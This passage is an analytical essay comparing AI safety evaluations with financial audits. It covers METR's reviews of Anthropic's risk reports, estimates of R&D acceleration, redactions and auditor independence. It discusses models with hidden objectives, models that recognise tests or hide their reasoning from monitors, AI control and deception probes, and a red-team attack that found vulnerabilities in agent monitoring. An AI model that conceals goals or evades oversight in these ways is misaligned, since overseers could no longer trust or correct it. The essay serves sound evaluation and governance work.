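4. Some models can distinguish tests from real use, so this kind of hiding is a practical concern.
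5. Therefore, good test results cannot verify that a hidden objective is absent.

The first premise is the weakest. Seth and Sankarapu examined 21 laws, guidelines and other frameworks, and inferred what each one assumes a developer can show. California's SB 53, for example, requires reports on catastrophic-risk assessments and serious incidents, which they take to be meaningful only if the developer can establish that dangerous properties are absent. But a law can require a company to describe its assessment without requiring proof that the assessment is right. Seth and Sankarapu concede that regulators may have chosen to hold companies accountable for procedures because certainty about outcomes is unattainable. They checked only four of the 21 frameworks against the primary legal text.

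The third premise is correct for a model that hides its objective perfectly, but not for one that occasionally slips, so testing can still provide evidence. Suppose a practitioner initially thinks there is a 10% chance that a model has a hidden objective. If such a model would reveal it in 0.1% of tests, it has only a 5% chance of passing 3,000 independent tests, and a clean result reduces the practitioner's estimate to about 0.55%. If the model would never slip, the estimate stays at 10%. If the practitioner considers these two kinds of hidden objective equally likely, the estimate falls to about 5.5%, and further testing can hardly reduce it below 5.3% because a model that never slips would pass every test.

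Supporters of behavioural testing might say that this is enough, since neither aviation regulators nor auditors demand certainty. Seth and Sankarapu reply that engineers understand how aircraft fail much better than anyone understands how advanced AI fails, and that physics limits what an aircraft can do. They accept behavioural evidence for narrower claims, such as the presence of a capability or the size of a bias. A claim about the rate of bad responses in real conversations seems to belong with these, since a bad response is itself a behaviour.

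The best reply to their argument is to verify a different claim. Under an approach called AI control, the developer restricts a model's permissions, monitors its actions and requires approval for dangerous ones, to limit the damage even if the model has a hidden objective. Practitioners can test these safeguards by trying to defeat them. Seth and Sankarapu answer that control limits risk only while the safeguards hold, and that legal requirements often concern the model itself. They are right about the safeguards, and this point becomes more important as models get better at evading them. Their point about legal requirements depends on their doubtful first premise. Control can therefore support a conclusion about a particular deployment, but not a certification that the model has no hidden objectives.

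Seth and Sankarapu would add evidence from inside the model. One method is a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads the model's internal activity instead of its answers. In one experiment they cite, probes caught 95% to 99% of deceptive responses while wrongly flagging 1% of honest ones. Outside evaluators usually lack the access needed to use probes. The strongest objection to the proposal, they think, is that a probe may give repeatable results without measuring what makes the model safe or unsafe. They suggest combining probes with two other kinds of internal evidence and running a pilot. If the pilot fails, they think governments should ask developers to substantiate narrower claims.

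### The expectation gap

Accountants have argued since at least the 1970s about the expectation gap, the difference between what auditors can verify and what readers of financial statements expect auditors to verify. A clean audit opinion means only that the auditor has concluded that a company's financial statements are fairly presented, which can be true even when the results are terrible. Many readers take it as a sign that the company is honest and financially healthy.

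Readers can misunderstand safety figures in the same way, even when no auditor is involved. The updated GPT-5 followed OpenAI's rules 91% of the time in a test of more than 1,000 difficult conversations about self-harm and suicide. OpenAI said it had chosen these conversations to provoke failures, and that the error rates did not represent ordinary use. ABC7 News still reported that OpenAI admits its tools fail to direct people to crisis helplines "9% of the time". It appears to have taken the remaining 9% from the test and applied it to real users and to one specific behaviour. This misreading made ChatGPT look worse, but a reader could as easily see "91% compliant" beside an auditor's name and conclude that the auditor had certified ChatGPT as safe.

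Suppose a practitioner had given a clean opinion on OpenAI's 0.15% estimate. The opinion would cover how many people showed signs of suicidal planning, but not how ChatGPT answered them or whether anyone else found out. A year later, *ChatGPT's teen suicide safeguards failed to alert parents* (Chakarian, 2026) described a report that one of these safeguards had failed. The same week, *Child safety group calls ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk* (Bonifacic, 2026) reported on tests in which Common Sense Media found failures in five areas. Neither finding would have contradicted the opinion, but a parent who had read the opinion as a verdict on ChatGPT's safety would have felt misled.

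Precise wording can narrow the gap. A practitioner could name the product, the week, the criteria and the margin of error, and add in the same paragraph: "We did not assess how the model responded to these users." Brundage and colleagues also want audit findings to list their assumptions and expire automatically when an important one no longer holds. A conclusion about a safety rate would then expire when the company changed the model, the filters or the classifier enough to affect the result.

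## Estimates and withheld evidence in the reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

A developer can measure a safety rate by counting cases, but it can only estimate how much AI speeds up research, because the same research was never done without AI. Anthropic gave such an estimate in August 2026 in its Risk Report, a periodic assessment of the dangers of its own models. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), the company wrote that Claude produced a "large majority" of the code added to its production software, and that AI made its research significantly faster, though not yet twice as fast. METR read a private version of the report, in which the estimate was much closer to a doubling than the public wording suggested.

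### How auditors test an estimate

Company accounts contain many estimates, such as how many of a bank's borrowers will default or how many of a carmaker's cars will need repairs under warranty. ISA 540 (Revised) is the international standard for auditing such estimates. It covers financial statements, so it does not formally apply to a number in a safety report, but a practitioner examining Anthropic's figure could borrow its methods.

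Auditors can get evidence about an estimate in three ways, and they often combine them:

- They can look at later events. If a borrower goes bankrupt in January, that tells the auditor a lot about what the loan was worth in December.
- They can test how management made the estimate, by checking whether the method suits the purpose, whether the data are accurate and complete, and whether the assumptions are reasonable.
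- They can make their own estimate, as a single figure or a range. The range may include only amounts that the evidence supports.

Suppose a carmaker sets aside $10 million for repairs and the auditor's estimate ranges from $12 million to $15 million. The misstatement is at least $2 million, the difference between the carmaker's figure and the low end of the auditor's range. If the carmaker had set aside $12.5 million, there would be no misstatement, even if the auditor privately thought $14 million more likely.

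ISA 540 also requires auditors to look for bias, because managers can make a series of judgements that are each defensible but all lean the same way. One check is to compare last year's estimates with the actual results. Auditors must also consider whether the company has told readers enough about the uncertainty. This matters most when the reasonable range is wide, because an auditor may then accept the number but seriously object to how confidently the company presents it.

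An AI company could have reasons to report either a high or a low figure for research speed-up. A high figure might impress investors, and Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public while METR did its work (Chan and Huamani, 2026, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*). But a figure below two kept the company under a threshold in its own safety policy.

### METR's reviews up to May 2026

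METR's first reviews tested Anthropic's reasoning, much as an auditor tests management's method. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, October 2025) assessed the risk that a deployed model would act against its developer's intentions and so contribute to a later catastrophe. It concluded that this risk was very low but not fully negligible. Anthropic published the report with a review by its own staff and another by METR.

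For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic supplied the unredacted report, its internal review, sample data from tests of the models' behaviour, and written and spoken answers to questions. METR also asked Anthropic to complete an "assurance checklist" confirming the assumptions its argument most depended on. The checklist resembles a written representation in an audit, and a company willing to mislead METR in an interview could also do so on a checklist. METR followed up on some answers, asking, for example, how Anthropic had checked the accuracy of its monitoring and whether any employee had raised concerns as a whistleblower.

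METR graded each problem by its effect on the main conclusion, much as auditors use materiality. A minor issue was very unlikely to change the conclusion, a significant one made a supporting claim less certain, and a critical one was likely to change the conclusion. The count fell from 17 minor and six significant issues in an earlier version of the review to nine minor and three significant in the final version, partly because Anthropic revised its report between versions. Companies also correct errors during financial audits, but readers of an audit opinion don't usually learn how many.

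One remaining issue was Anthropic's claim that Claude Opus 4 could not reliably hide its reasoning on complex tasks. METR thought a model might act on bad goals without writing them down, so the absence of suspicious text was weaker evidence than Anthropic supposed. METR still agreed that the risk was low, partly because the model's capabilities were limited.

The March 2026 review of a similar report on Claude Opus 4.6 reached the same overall verdict with more reservations. METR considered several supporting claims weak without further analysis. It was concerned that the model might have recognised that it was being tested in some cases, and it knew of minor misbehaviour that Anthropic's assessment had missed. METR wrote that it would have been less confident if the public had not already used the model for weeks without a major incident. An auditor would recognise this as evidence from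 later events. A few weeks without a major incident is good evidence against frequent, visible failures, but not against rare ones or a model that waits for a better opportunity to misbehave.

That month METR also published its own test, in which one staff member spent three weeks attacking some of the systems that monitor AI agents inside Anthropic and found several new vulnerabilities, according to METR's *Updates*. Unlike the two reviews, this test did not depend on Anthropic's account of how well the systems worked.

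METR was much more critical in May, when it reviewed the part of Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report about AI automating research and development (R&D). Anthropic had concluded that the risk of a catastrophe from such automation was very low. METR wrote that the report did not adequately support that conclusion. It also objected that Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly accelerate research before it could automate all of it.

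Many of the problems were in a survey of Anthropic's staff about their use of the model. METR criticised the survey's sample size, framing and coarse questions, and found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a negative one. To see why this could matter, suppose a company asks 15 researchers whether a model could replace a junior colleague. Fourteen say no and one leaves the question blank. If the company counts the blank as a no, it can report that nobody said yes. But if the 15 are a random sample from a large staff, up to 18% of the staff could still say yes, at 95% confidence. If the company cautiously counts the blank as a yes, that limit rises to 28%.

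A larger survey would reduce the sampling error, but it would not correct for people's poor judgment of how much AI helps them. METR (2026) notes that participants in its early-2025 study overestimated AI's effect on their time on tasks by 40 percentage points on average. With an error that large, someone who reports saving 20% of their time may be taking 20% longer.

METR nevertheless agreed with Anthropic's conclusion about the February models. Its own tests indicated that Claude Opus 4.6 could not carry out R&D in key domains, and nobody had publicly reported the model automating one. METR would probably have disagreed if it had seen only the evidence in the report. The conclusion was therefore probably right, but the report alone gave readers little reason to believe it.

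### METR's own estimate

For the next review METR could make an independent estimate. Staff equivalent to about two and a half full-time people worked on it from 12 August to 29 October 2026 and held about 15 interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Anthropic gave them data on pretraining, reinforcement learning and training compute, along with benchmark scores for unreleased models, its own analyses of the speed-up and forecasts for a future model. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes METR's description of this access as unprecedented. (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.)

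The main public measurement uses the AECI, Anthropic's index of overall capability, which combines scores from many benchmarks. METR compared how fast Anthropic's models gained points from March 2024 to October 2025 with how fast they gained them afterward. The table gives METR's main results, as Bot Mutiny reports them.

| Quantity | METR's result |
|---|---|
| Growth of the AECI since October 2025, relative to the earlier rate | 1.9 times |
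| 95% confidence interval | 1.5 to 2.8 times |
| Range across other reasonable ways to do the analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Result with models from all developers included | 1.4 times |
| Overall judgement, including evidence that readers cannot see | About 2 times, with 1.3 or 3 no surprise |
| Share of the current acceleration due to AI | A majority, perhaps about 80% |

The confidence interval is narrower than the real uncertainty because, as *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) explains, it covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. The wider range comes from changing the assumed distribution of benchmark task difficulty. The index has no natural unit, so this assumption helps determine whether ten points near the top represent as much progress as ten points lower down. Most of the alternative assumptions fitted the data about equally well, so the data could not show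 which was right.

The choice of baseline matters as much. Suppose, for illustration, that the index rose by 10 points a year in the earlier period and by 19 afterwards, a ratio of 1.9. If the earlier period was unusually slow for Anthropic and a fairer baseline was 12 points a year, the ratio falls to about 1.6. METR listed an unusually slow baseline among the reasons its estimate could be too high. It also suggested that the result with all developers' models may have been lower because the index underrated Anthropic's earlier models, or because Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other developers do.

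Including unreleased models improved the estimate. Mowshowitz writes that the latest internal models raised it to about 1.9, from about 1.7 in a document Anthropic had published with an earlier model. With only the released models, a reader could still have argued that progress had jumped once and then returned to its old pace. However, METR did not ask to run the unreleased models, so it relied on Anthropic's scores for them. An auditor would have checked a sample of those scores against the logs of the test runs.

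The 80% figure is even less certain. METR confidently ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause of the acceleration, but thought that factors other than AI had probably played a large part in late 2025. One Anthropic researcher said hiring was probably the biggest factor. Another reported trying far more ideas now that AI could set up experiments that used to take a day or two. The staff did not agree on how much of the acceleration came from AI.

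Staff also estimated their own speed-up in informal polls on Slack, the company's chat system, by adding emoji reactions, and the average was about 12 times. METR treated this as very loose evidence. Even if the estimate is right, research progress may speed up by less, because researchers still have to wait for chips to run their experiments.

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, tried to reconcile the two numbers. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment and did not see the unredacted version. More training compute also improves models, and it was not growing any faster. So if better algorithms alone were responsible for doubling overall progress, their own pace must have risen by more than that, perhaps two to three times. Cotra then assumes that labour and computing power for experiments matter equally:

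pace of algorithmic progress = √(labour × experiment compute).

Making progress two to three times as fast with the same compute requires four to nine times as much labour. Cotra raises this to about ten times, close to the staff's figure of twelve, because new ideas get harder to find.

An auditor might run a similar check to see whether two reported figures are compatible, but it would be weak corroboration here. The initial requirement is only about three to five times as much labour if labour has an exponent of two thirds instead of one half, and eight to 27 times as much if the exponent is one third. Nobody has measured the exponent well enough to choose between these values, so a poll average of six or 20 would also have been compatible with some reasonable version of the formula.

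### The public wording and the private estimate

In the private version of the August report, Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. According to Brinsa, Anthropic considered this estimate more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall." METR calculated from figures in the private report that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

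The estimate passes the test in ISA 540, because 1.97 lies well inside the range of 1.3 to 3 that would not have surprised METR. The public statement was literally consistent with the company's best guess. But 1.97 is only 0.03 below 2, while the results of METR's alternative analyses span 1.8, or 60 times as much, so nobody could know that the true value was below 2. A reader who saw "not yet by a factor of 2" might reasonably have imagined 1.3 or 1.5, and had no way to learn that the company thought the value could already be above 2. An auditor would have asked Anthropic to publish the estimate with its range, or at least the sentence that appeared only in the private version.

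The omission was material because a decision depended on whether the figure was above or below two. As Cotra describes it, Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". The company meets this threshold if it observes or expects overall progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, and if AI automation is a plausible cause. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risks from the models of mid-July were low, but also considered it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

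Some of the disagreement may come from different definitions. METR's central figure compares the current pace of progress with an earlier one, whereas Anthropic's public statement, as Benzinga describes it, compares research with AI to research without it. If the pace has doubled and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, the pace without AI would have been 1.2 times the old one. AI has therefore multiplied it by 2 / 1.2, or about 1.7. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) also puts the part due to AI at 1.7 times. Under Anthropic's definition, its statement could be correct even if METR's estimate is right.

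The threshold, however, concerns overall progress, and AI only has to be a plausible cause of the acceleration, so a twofold overall acceleration would be enough. But the policy's baseline is the fastest sustained earlier rate, which may be higher than the average rate METR used. Someone could therefore accept every number METR published and still be unsure whether Anthropic had crossed its threshold, though Cotra thinks it had.

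The wording in August tended to make the risk look lower, and the miscounted survey answer in February presumably did too. An auditor would record both as possible signs of bias at Anthropic and look for more. But two examples are not much evidence of a pattern, and the company's next step made the risk look higher. In early November it told investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. In an amended filing on 10 November it said that it had met the threshold, based on expected progress rather than on what it had observed from current models.

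That statement is based on a forecast, so a practitioner could have tested only the forecast's assumptions and the accuracy of the company's earlier forecasts. METR saw some of Anthropic's forecasts, but readers of its assessment did not.

### What Anthropic withheld, and why

Anthropic could redact any non-public information from the November assessment. In return, METR could disclose that Anthropic had done so and whether any finding depended significantly on the missing material. METR wrote in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that it had freely shared its highest-level conclusions, but that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Bot Mutiny lists the main gaps as key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. METR included a table of the important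 evidence it could and could not discuss.

The redactions matter more because, according to METR, much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, and both its own researchers and Anthropic's were very uncertain about them. Brinsa adds that METR's team was not unanimous about the central conclusion. A different team might have settled on 1.5 from the same files. METR acknowledged that readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

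Anthropic said the redactions were aimed at confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". Brinsa reports that Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder, accepted that they made METR's work harder to check. He defended them by saying that the details had commercial value and might help rivals speed up their own research. The second reason is better than the usual appeal to trade secrets, because if the danger is that AI research is speeding up, publishing what speeds it up could make the danger worse. But the same redactions also protect Anthropic's lead, and outsiders cannot tell which reason decided a particular case.

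METR recorded Anthropic's reason for withholding evidence without endorsing it. The reason is stronger for some information than for other information. A detailed account of a training method could clearly help a competitor. It is less clear that a competitor would gain much from a rounded estimate of algorithmic progress or a general description of a bottleneck, although just knowing that an approach works can be valuable.

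METR could say more in October 2025, when Anthropic redacted small parts of its own report and asked METR to comment on the scope of the cuts, the reasons for them, how they weighed against the public interest, and whether they affected any disagreement. METR found the redactions reasonable on balance and confirmed that the public version marked each one where it occurred. METR also recommended summarising two important pieces of hidden information, and Anthropic added details on both. For the March 2026 review, METR saw five passages that Anthropic had removed from the public report. The report that METR reviewed in May had no specific redactions to comment on but relied heavily on non-public evidence, and METR did not assess whether Anthropic was right to leave that evidence out.

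In those cases Anthropic removed parts of its own argument, and METR could tell readers whether the gaps mattered. In November 2026 Anthropic removed parts of METR's argument. METR could again say where the gaps were, but no third party had read the full text to judge whether METR's conclusion followed from it.

The number of redactions is a poor guide to how much a reader can learn, because a company has little to remove from a review when the reviewers have seen little. Anthropic had the right to veto publication of *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). It made no redactions, and METR changed none of its conclusions. But the three reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal report and called their review relatively lightweight.

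METR worked under different terms for a 2026 report on risks from AI agents at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. It gave each company a private report. The companies could then approve which non-public evidence went into the public version, but had no editorial control.

Midway through the assessment, before METR had reached a conclusion, Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between making models more capable and making them safer. This did not undermine the speed-up estimate, which addressed a different question. In an assurance engagement, however, the practitioner would have to ask why the client had narrowed the work and whether users still got what they needed. METR noted that it could lose future access if it criticised redactions, a pressure that any evaluator without a legal right of access would face.

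### Private working papers in financial audits

Readers of a financial audit don't see the evidence either. Auditors keep it in confidential working papers, and investors get an opinion of a few pages. METR's assessment disclosed more than such an opinion does, since it gave ranges, alternative analyses and a list of ways it could be wrong.

But other people can check an auditor's working papers. The international standard ISA 230 requires that an experienced auditor with no previous connection to the engagement be able to understand from them what the team did, what it found and why it reached its conclusions. For audits of listed companies, a second auditor reviews the main judgements before the firm issues its opinion. PCAOB inspectors can later demand the file, and so can a court if investors sue. The inspectors examine only a fraction of audits, but the auditor doesn't know in advance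 which ones.

METR's assessment has no comparable outside reader. METR had a colleague check one team member's work because that team member had received and declined a job offer from Anthropic, but both reviewers worked for METR. METR takes no payment from the companies it assesses, which removes one source of pressure but does not give anyone else access to its file.

Auditors also have more control over what they publish. In audits of listed companies, they must describe the matters that needed the most attention. Unless the law bans disclosure, ISA 701 allows them to omit one only in extremely rare cases where the harm from disclosing it would outweigh the benefit to the public. The auditor makes that decision after hearing the company's objections, whereas under the November terms Anthropic made the decision and METR could only report that decision.

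Another evaluator bound by the same confidentiality terms could read the full text without showing it to competitors, so Anthropic's reasons for secrecy would allow a second reading. Mowshowitz, who accepts the redactions as a condition of getting the assessment at all, supports a proposal for the US Congress to subpoena the company. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects some of the company's directors, could also request an outside review of the August Risk Report, but had not done so when Mowshowitz wrote *Anthropic Risk Report*.

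### How the reviews compare with assurance engagements

These projects all involve three parties (Anthropic, METR and the public) and end in a written report. They differ in who does the measuring and in the other three elements of an assurance engagement. The ratings in the table are rough.

| METR's work | Closest type | Subject matter | Criteria | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025: sabotage risk | Attestation | Identifiable, hard to measure | Weak: "very low" has no agreed meaning | Good: internal files, written answers, interviews |
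| March 2026: sabotage risk of Opus 4.6 | Attestation | Same | Weak, for the same reason | Fairly good: unredacted report and other materials |
| March 2026: monitoring systems | Direct | Clear | Fairly good: an attack succeeds or fails | Good: METR's own attacks |
| May 2026: automated R&D | Attestation | Identifiable, hard to measure | Weak, for the same reason | Mixed: a poor survey, better evidence from elsewhere |
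| October 2026: misalignment | Attestation | Identifiable, hard to measure | Weak | Thin: the internal report alone |
| November 2026: R&D section of the August report | Attestation | Measurable in part | Mixed: a numerical threshold, but an unclear baseline | Extensive, mostly from the company |
| November 2026: acceleration | Mostly direct | Measurable in part | Fairly good: METR explained its index and periods | Extensive, but unavailable to readers |

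The criteria are the most persistent weakness. Two reviewers could agree on every fact about Claude Opus 4 and still disagree on whether the risk was "very low", because Anthropic attached no probability or amount of harm to those words. METR's grades for information and reasoning help readers follow its judgement, but they don't define the risk. The November assessment was better because it measured growth in a named index over stated periods, although METR was uncertain how that index related to capabilities outside well-specified tasks.

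Better access alone would not turn this work into reasonable assurance. Even if METR had seen every file at Anthropic during its 2026 assessment of the acceleration, changing the assumption about task difficulty could still have moved the result from 1.1 to 2.9. A practitioner might therefore give a conclusion on a narrower statement, such as that Anthropic had correctly calculated 1.9 under a published method, with the range from other methods beside it.

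### Terms for embedded evaluators

Anthropic began to change its arrangements with evaluators on 18 September 2026, when it announced a partnership with the consulting company Accenture. Each company expected to invest at least $1 billion in the partnership over five years. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) describes evaluators who would work inside AI companies with access comparable to an employee's. They would be able to watch models develop during training, follow decisions, speak directly to staff and report incidents.

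Such access could address a weakness of the earlier reviews. A reviewer who receives only a finished report has to know what to ask for, but one in the office might hear about a failed test that the report omitted. Auditors similarly value watching a company count its stock over reading the totals afterwards.

In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced employee-like access for a team from METR. The company acknowledged that it could not publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious users and some, such as compute and training information, was commercially sensitive. Instead, it would let evaluators see this material and publish "evidence and reasoned conclusions". It also said evaluators needed expertise and independence, including holding no equity in the company they assess.

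Anthropic provides equipment and office space for METR's six-person team, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic can still require redactions of certain sensitive findings. Irene Solaiman is head of policy at the AI company Hugging Face, which was in early talks to become an evaluator. She said that expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access. An outsider can repeat a test only if the evaluator may publish how it worked or share the details in confidence.

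In its September announcement, Anthropic said there were not yet any standards for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it, and no settled system for funding them.

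## Who appoints, pays and regulates the auditor

Evaluators with an employee's access are harder to deceive, but what they do after finding a problem depends on who can dismiss them, who pays them, and whether anyone checks their work. Accountants treat these as questions of independence.

The profession's international code of ethics divides independence into two parts. Independence of mind, also called independence in fact, means that practitioners reach their conclusions without giving in to influences that would distort their judgement. Independence in appearance means that a reasonable outsider who knew about the practitioner's ties to the company would not think those ties had compromised that judgement. An evaluator who owned shares in OpenAI might still write an accurate and critical report about it, and would then be independent in fact but not in appearance. An evaluator who owned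 no shares but hoped for a job there could appear independent without being so in fact. Nobody can inspect a state of mind, so most of the rules deal with visible things such as shareholdings, fees and job offers.

### Finding a breach and reporting it

Linda DeAngelo (1981), in *Auditor Size and Audit Quality*, defined the quality of an audit as the probability, in the market's assessment, that the auditor will both discover a breach in the client's accounting system and report it:

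audit quality = P(discovery) × P(report, given discovery).

The first probability depends on the auditor's skill, procedures and amount of testing. The second is DeAngelo's measure of the auditor's independence from that client.

Better access raises the share of problems an evaluator discovers, but not the share of those discoveries it reports. Suppose an evaluator with limited access would discover 40% of a developer's serious problems and report half of those. Readers would learn of 20% of the problems. If full access doubled the discovery rate to 80%, they would learn of 40%, and even if the evaluator discovered every problem, they would learn of only 50%. An evaluator with limited access that reported 95% of its discoveries would inform readers of 38% of the problems, nearly as many as the evaluator with full access that reported half.

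Access can even make an evaluator less likely to report a problem it finds if publishing bad news could end that access, a risk that METR has acknowledged. A company that can veto a report or remove parts of it can also keep a finding from readers, even when the evaluator is willing to report it. A legal right to gain access and publish findings would help with both problems.

### The Gujarat experiment

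It is hard to measure how often auditors hide what they know, because outsiders rarely learn what an auditor left out. In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) measured this in the Indian state of Gujarat by sending a second team to repeat the auditors' measurements.

Since 1996 Gujarat has required factories with a high potential for pollution to hire a private auditor. The auditor visits in three seasons, measures pollutants in the factory's water and air, and reports to the factory and the state regulator. The scheme already had safeguards. Audit teams needed a new certificate every two years, an audit firm could work for the same factory for at most three years in a row, and the regulator could decertify auditors who filed false reports. But the factory chose and paid the auditor. A proper audit of a textile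 plant, the most common type in the study, cost about 40,000 rupees, but factories that reported a payment had paid 24,000 on average, so many auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements.

The experiment covered all 473 eligible factories around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. The researchers randomly placed about half of them under a new system with four parts:

- The researchers assigned an auditor to each factory at random, and the factory had to use that auditor.
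- A central pool paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a small profit.
- Engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings without warning, typically about ten days later. The researchers call these visits backchecks.
- In the second year, auditors' pay depended on how closely their readings matched the backchecks. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

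Under the old system, the auditors' reports bore little relation to actual pollution. For airborne particles, auditors placed 73% of factories between 75% and 100% of the legal limit, where a reading is legal but not suspiciously low. Backchecks found only 19% of factories in that range and 59% above the limit, compared with 7% above it in the audits. Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported 29% of readings as within the limit. They even reported some very clean factories as just below it, perhaps because making up a safe reading was cheaper than taking a real one.

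The new system reduced false reports of compliance by about 80%, to roughly 5% of readings. Auditors still placed 39% of factories just below the limit for particles, while backchecks found only 14% there. Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time, and they reported more violations at factories in the new one, so the improvement can't be due only to better auditors signing up.

Factories under the new system also polluted less. About six months after the last audits, their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower than that of factories under the old system. Most of the reduction was in water pollution, with no clear effect on air pollution. Part of the difference comes from extreme readings at a few factories under the old system, and capping the highest 1% of readings cuts the effect to 0.11 standard deviations. The share of readings within the limit hardly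 changed, because the dirtiest factories made most of the reductions. Those factories had the most to lose from honest reports, because the regulator threatened closure or cut off utilities in over 70% of cases where a reading was more than ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10% where it was less than 1.5 times the limit.

Duflo and colleagues cannot say how much each part of the new system contributed, because every factory in it got all the parts, and 473 factories were too few to test each part separately. They also doubt that some parts would work alone. Auditors could take a higher fee and keep inventing numbers if nobody checked them. If factories still chose their auditors, those known to be lenient would win business despite the backchecks. Random assignment would achieve little if the fee were too low to pay for the measurements.

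The accuracy bonus began a year after the rest of the new system. Reported pollution under the new system then jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations relative to the trend, which suggests the bonus had an effect of its own. This evidence is weaker than the main results because the researchers did not randomise the bonus separately.

The new system cost about $1,300 per factory, and a tentative estimate puts the benefits at $7,300. The experiment lasted only two years, and Duflo and colleagues warn the effect could fade, for example if the people doing the backchecks began to collude with the auditors. They also caution that other industries may differ, and suggest assigning auditors for longer than a year where the work requires time to learn a client's books, as in financial auditing.

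### Client payment and public inspection in financial audit

No one has run such an experiment in financial audit. In every market for outside audits that Duflo and colleagues knew of, companies hired their own auditors. DeAngelo's paper gives a reason to think this arrangement can still work. Auditors spend money learning about a new client and earn it back from later fees, which gives each client some leverage over them. But an audit firm that hides one client's breach risks losing all its other clients if people find out, and a large firm has more clients to lose.

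Arthur Andersen is a counterexample. In 2000 the firm, then one of the world's five largest auditors, earned $52 million from the energy company Enron, $25 million for the audit and $27 million for other work. That was about half a percent of Andersen's worldwide revenue, but Enron was far more important to its Houston office. When Carl Bass, an accounting specialist at Andersen, objected to some of Enron's accounting, Enron complained and Andersen removed him from Enron matters. Enron went bankrupt in December 2001 after admitting that it had overstated its profits for years. Andersen's staff had shredded Enron documents, and a jury convicted the firm of obstructing justice. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005, but by then Andersen had practically ceased to exist.

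At the time, large American audit firms reviewed one another's quality controls. Deloitte reviewed Andersen's and gave them a clean report within weeks of the bankruptcy. In 2002 Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which created the PCAOB to register, inspect and discipline the auditors of listed companies. The law also moved the choice of auditor from executives to a committee of independent directors, and banned auditors from selling many other services to the companies they audit. It did not change who pays the auditor. Duflo and colleagues note that three former chairmen of the US securities regulator supported forcing companies to change auditors periodically, but that the final law did not require it.

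Evidence on whether fees corrupt financial auditors is mixed. Frankel, Johnson and Nelson (2002) found more signs of earnings manipulation at companies that bought more non-audit services from their auditors. DeFond, Raghunandan and Subramanyam (2002) found no link between fees for these services and auditors' willingness to warn that a client might fail. Companies chose what to buy, so neither study is as informative as one that assigned purchases at random. Duflo and colleagues also cite a comparison of two credit rating agencies, one paid by the companies it rates and the other by investors. Their ratings differed more when the agency paid by companies plausibly had more business at stake.

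The evidence for public inspection is somewhat better. Some countries used to prevent the PCAOB from inspecting their auditors, even those with clients listed in the United States. Lamoreaux (2016), in *Does PCAOB Inspection Access Improve Audit Quality?*, compared these auditors with foreign auditors whom the PCAOB could inspect. The auditors open to inspection more often warned that a client might fail, and more often reported serious weaknesses in clients' controls. Even so, the PCAOB found in 2023 that auditors had not gathered enough evidence for their opinions in 46% of the audits it inspected, although it deliberately picks many risky ones.

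### The Illinois audit law

Illinois was the first US state to require independent audits of frontier AI developers. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) passed the Senate 52 to 5 and the House 110 to 0, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026). The governor signed it in July 2026. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) confirms that neither California nor New York law has an equivalent audit requirement.

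The duty applies to developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year, counting affiliates. From 1 January 2028, or 90 days after a developer first qualifies if that is later, the developer must hire a third-party auditor every year. The auditor checks whether the developer has published a safety framework, followed it, and met its other duties under the same section of the Act. The auditor also assesses the developer's internal controls.

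The Act addresses several of the problems in METR's reviews. The auditor has a right to all materials reasonably necessary for the work, including unredacted versions of what the developer has published. Neither party may have a financial interest in the other, and payment may not depend on the results. The report must name the people who did the audit, disclose their conflicts of interest and describe their methods. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy within 30 days. The developer may redact only for certain reasons, such as trade secrets or public safety, and must describe and justify the redactions as far as those reasons allow.

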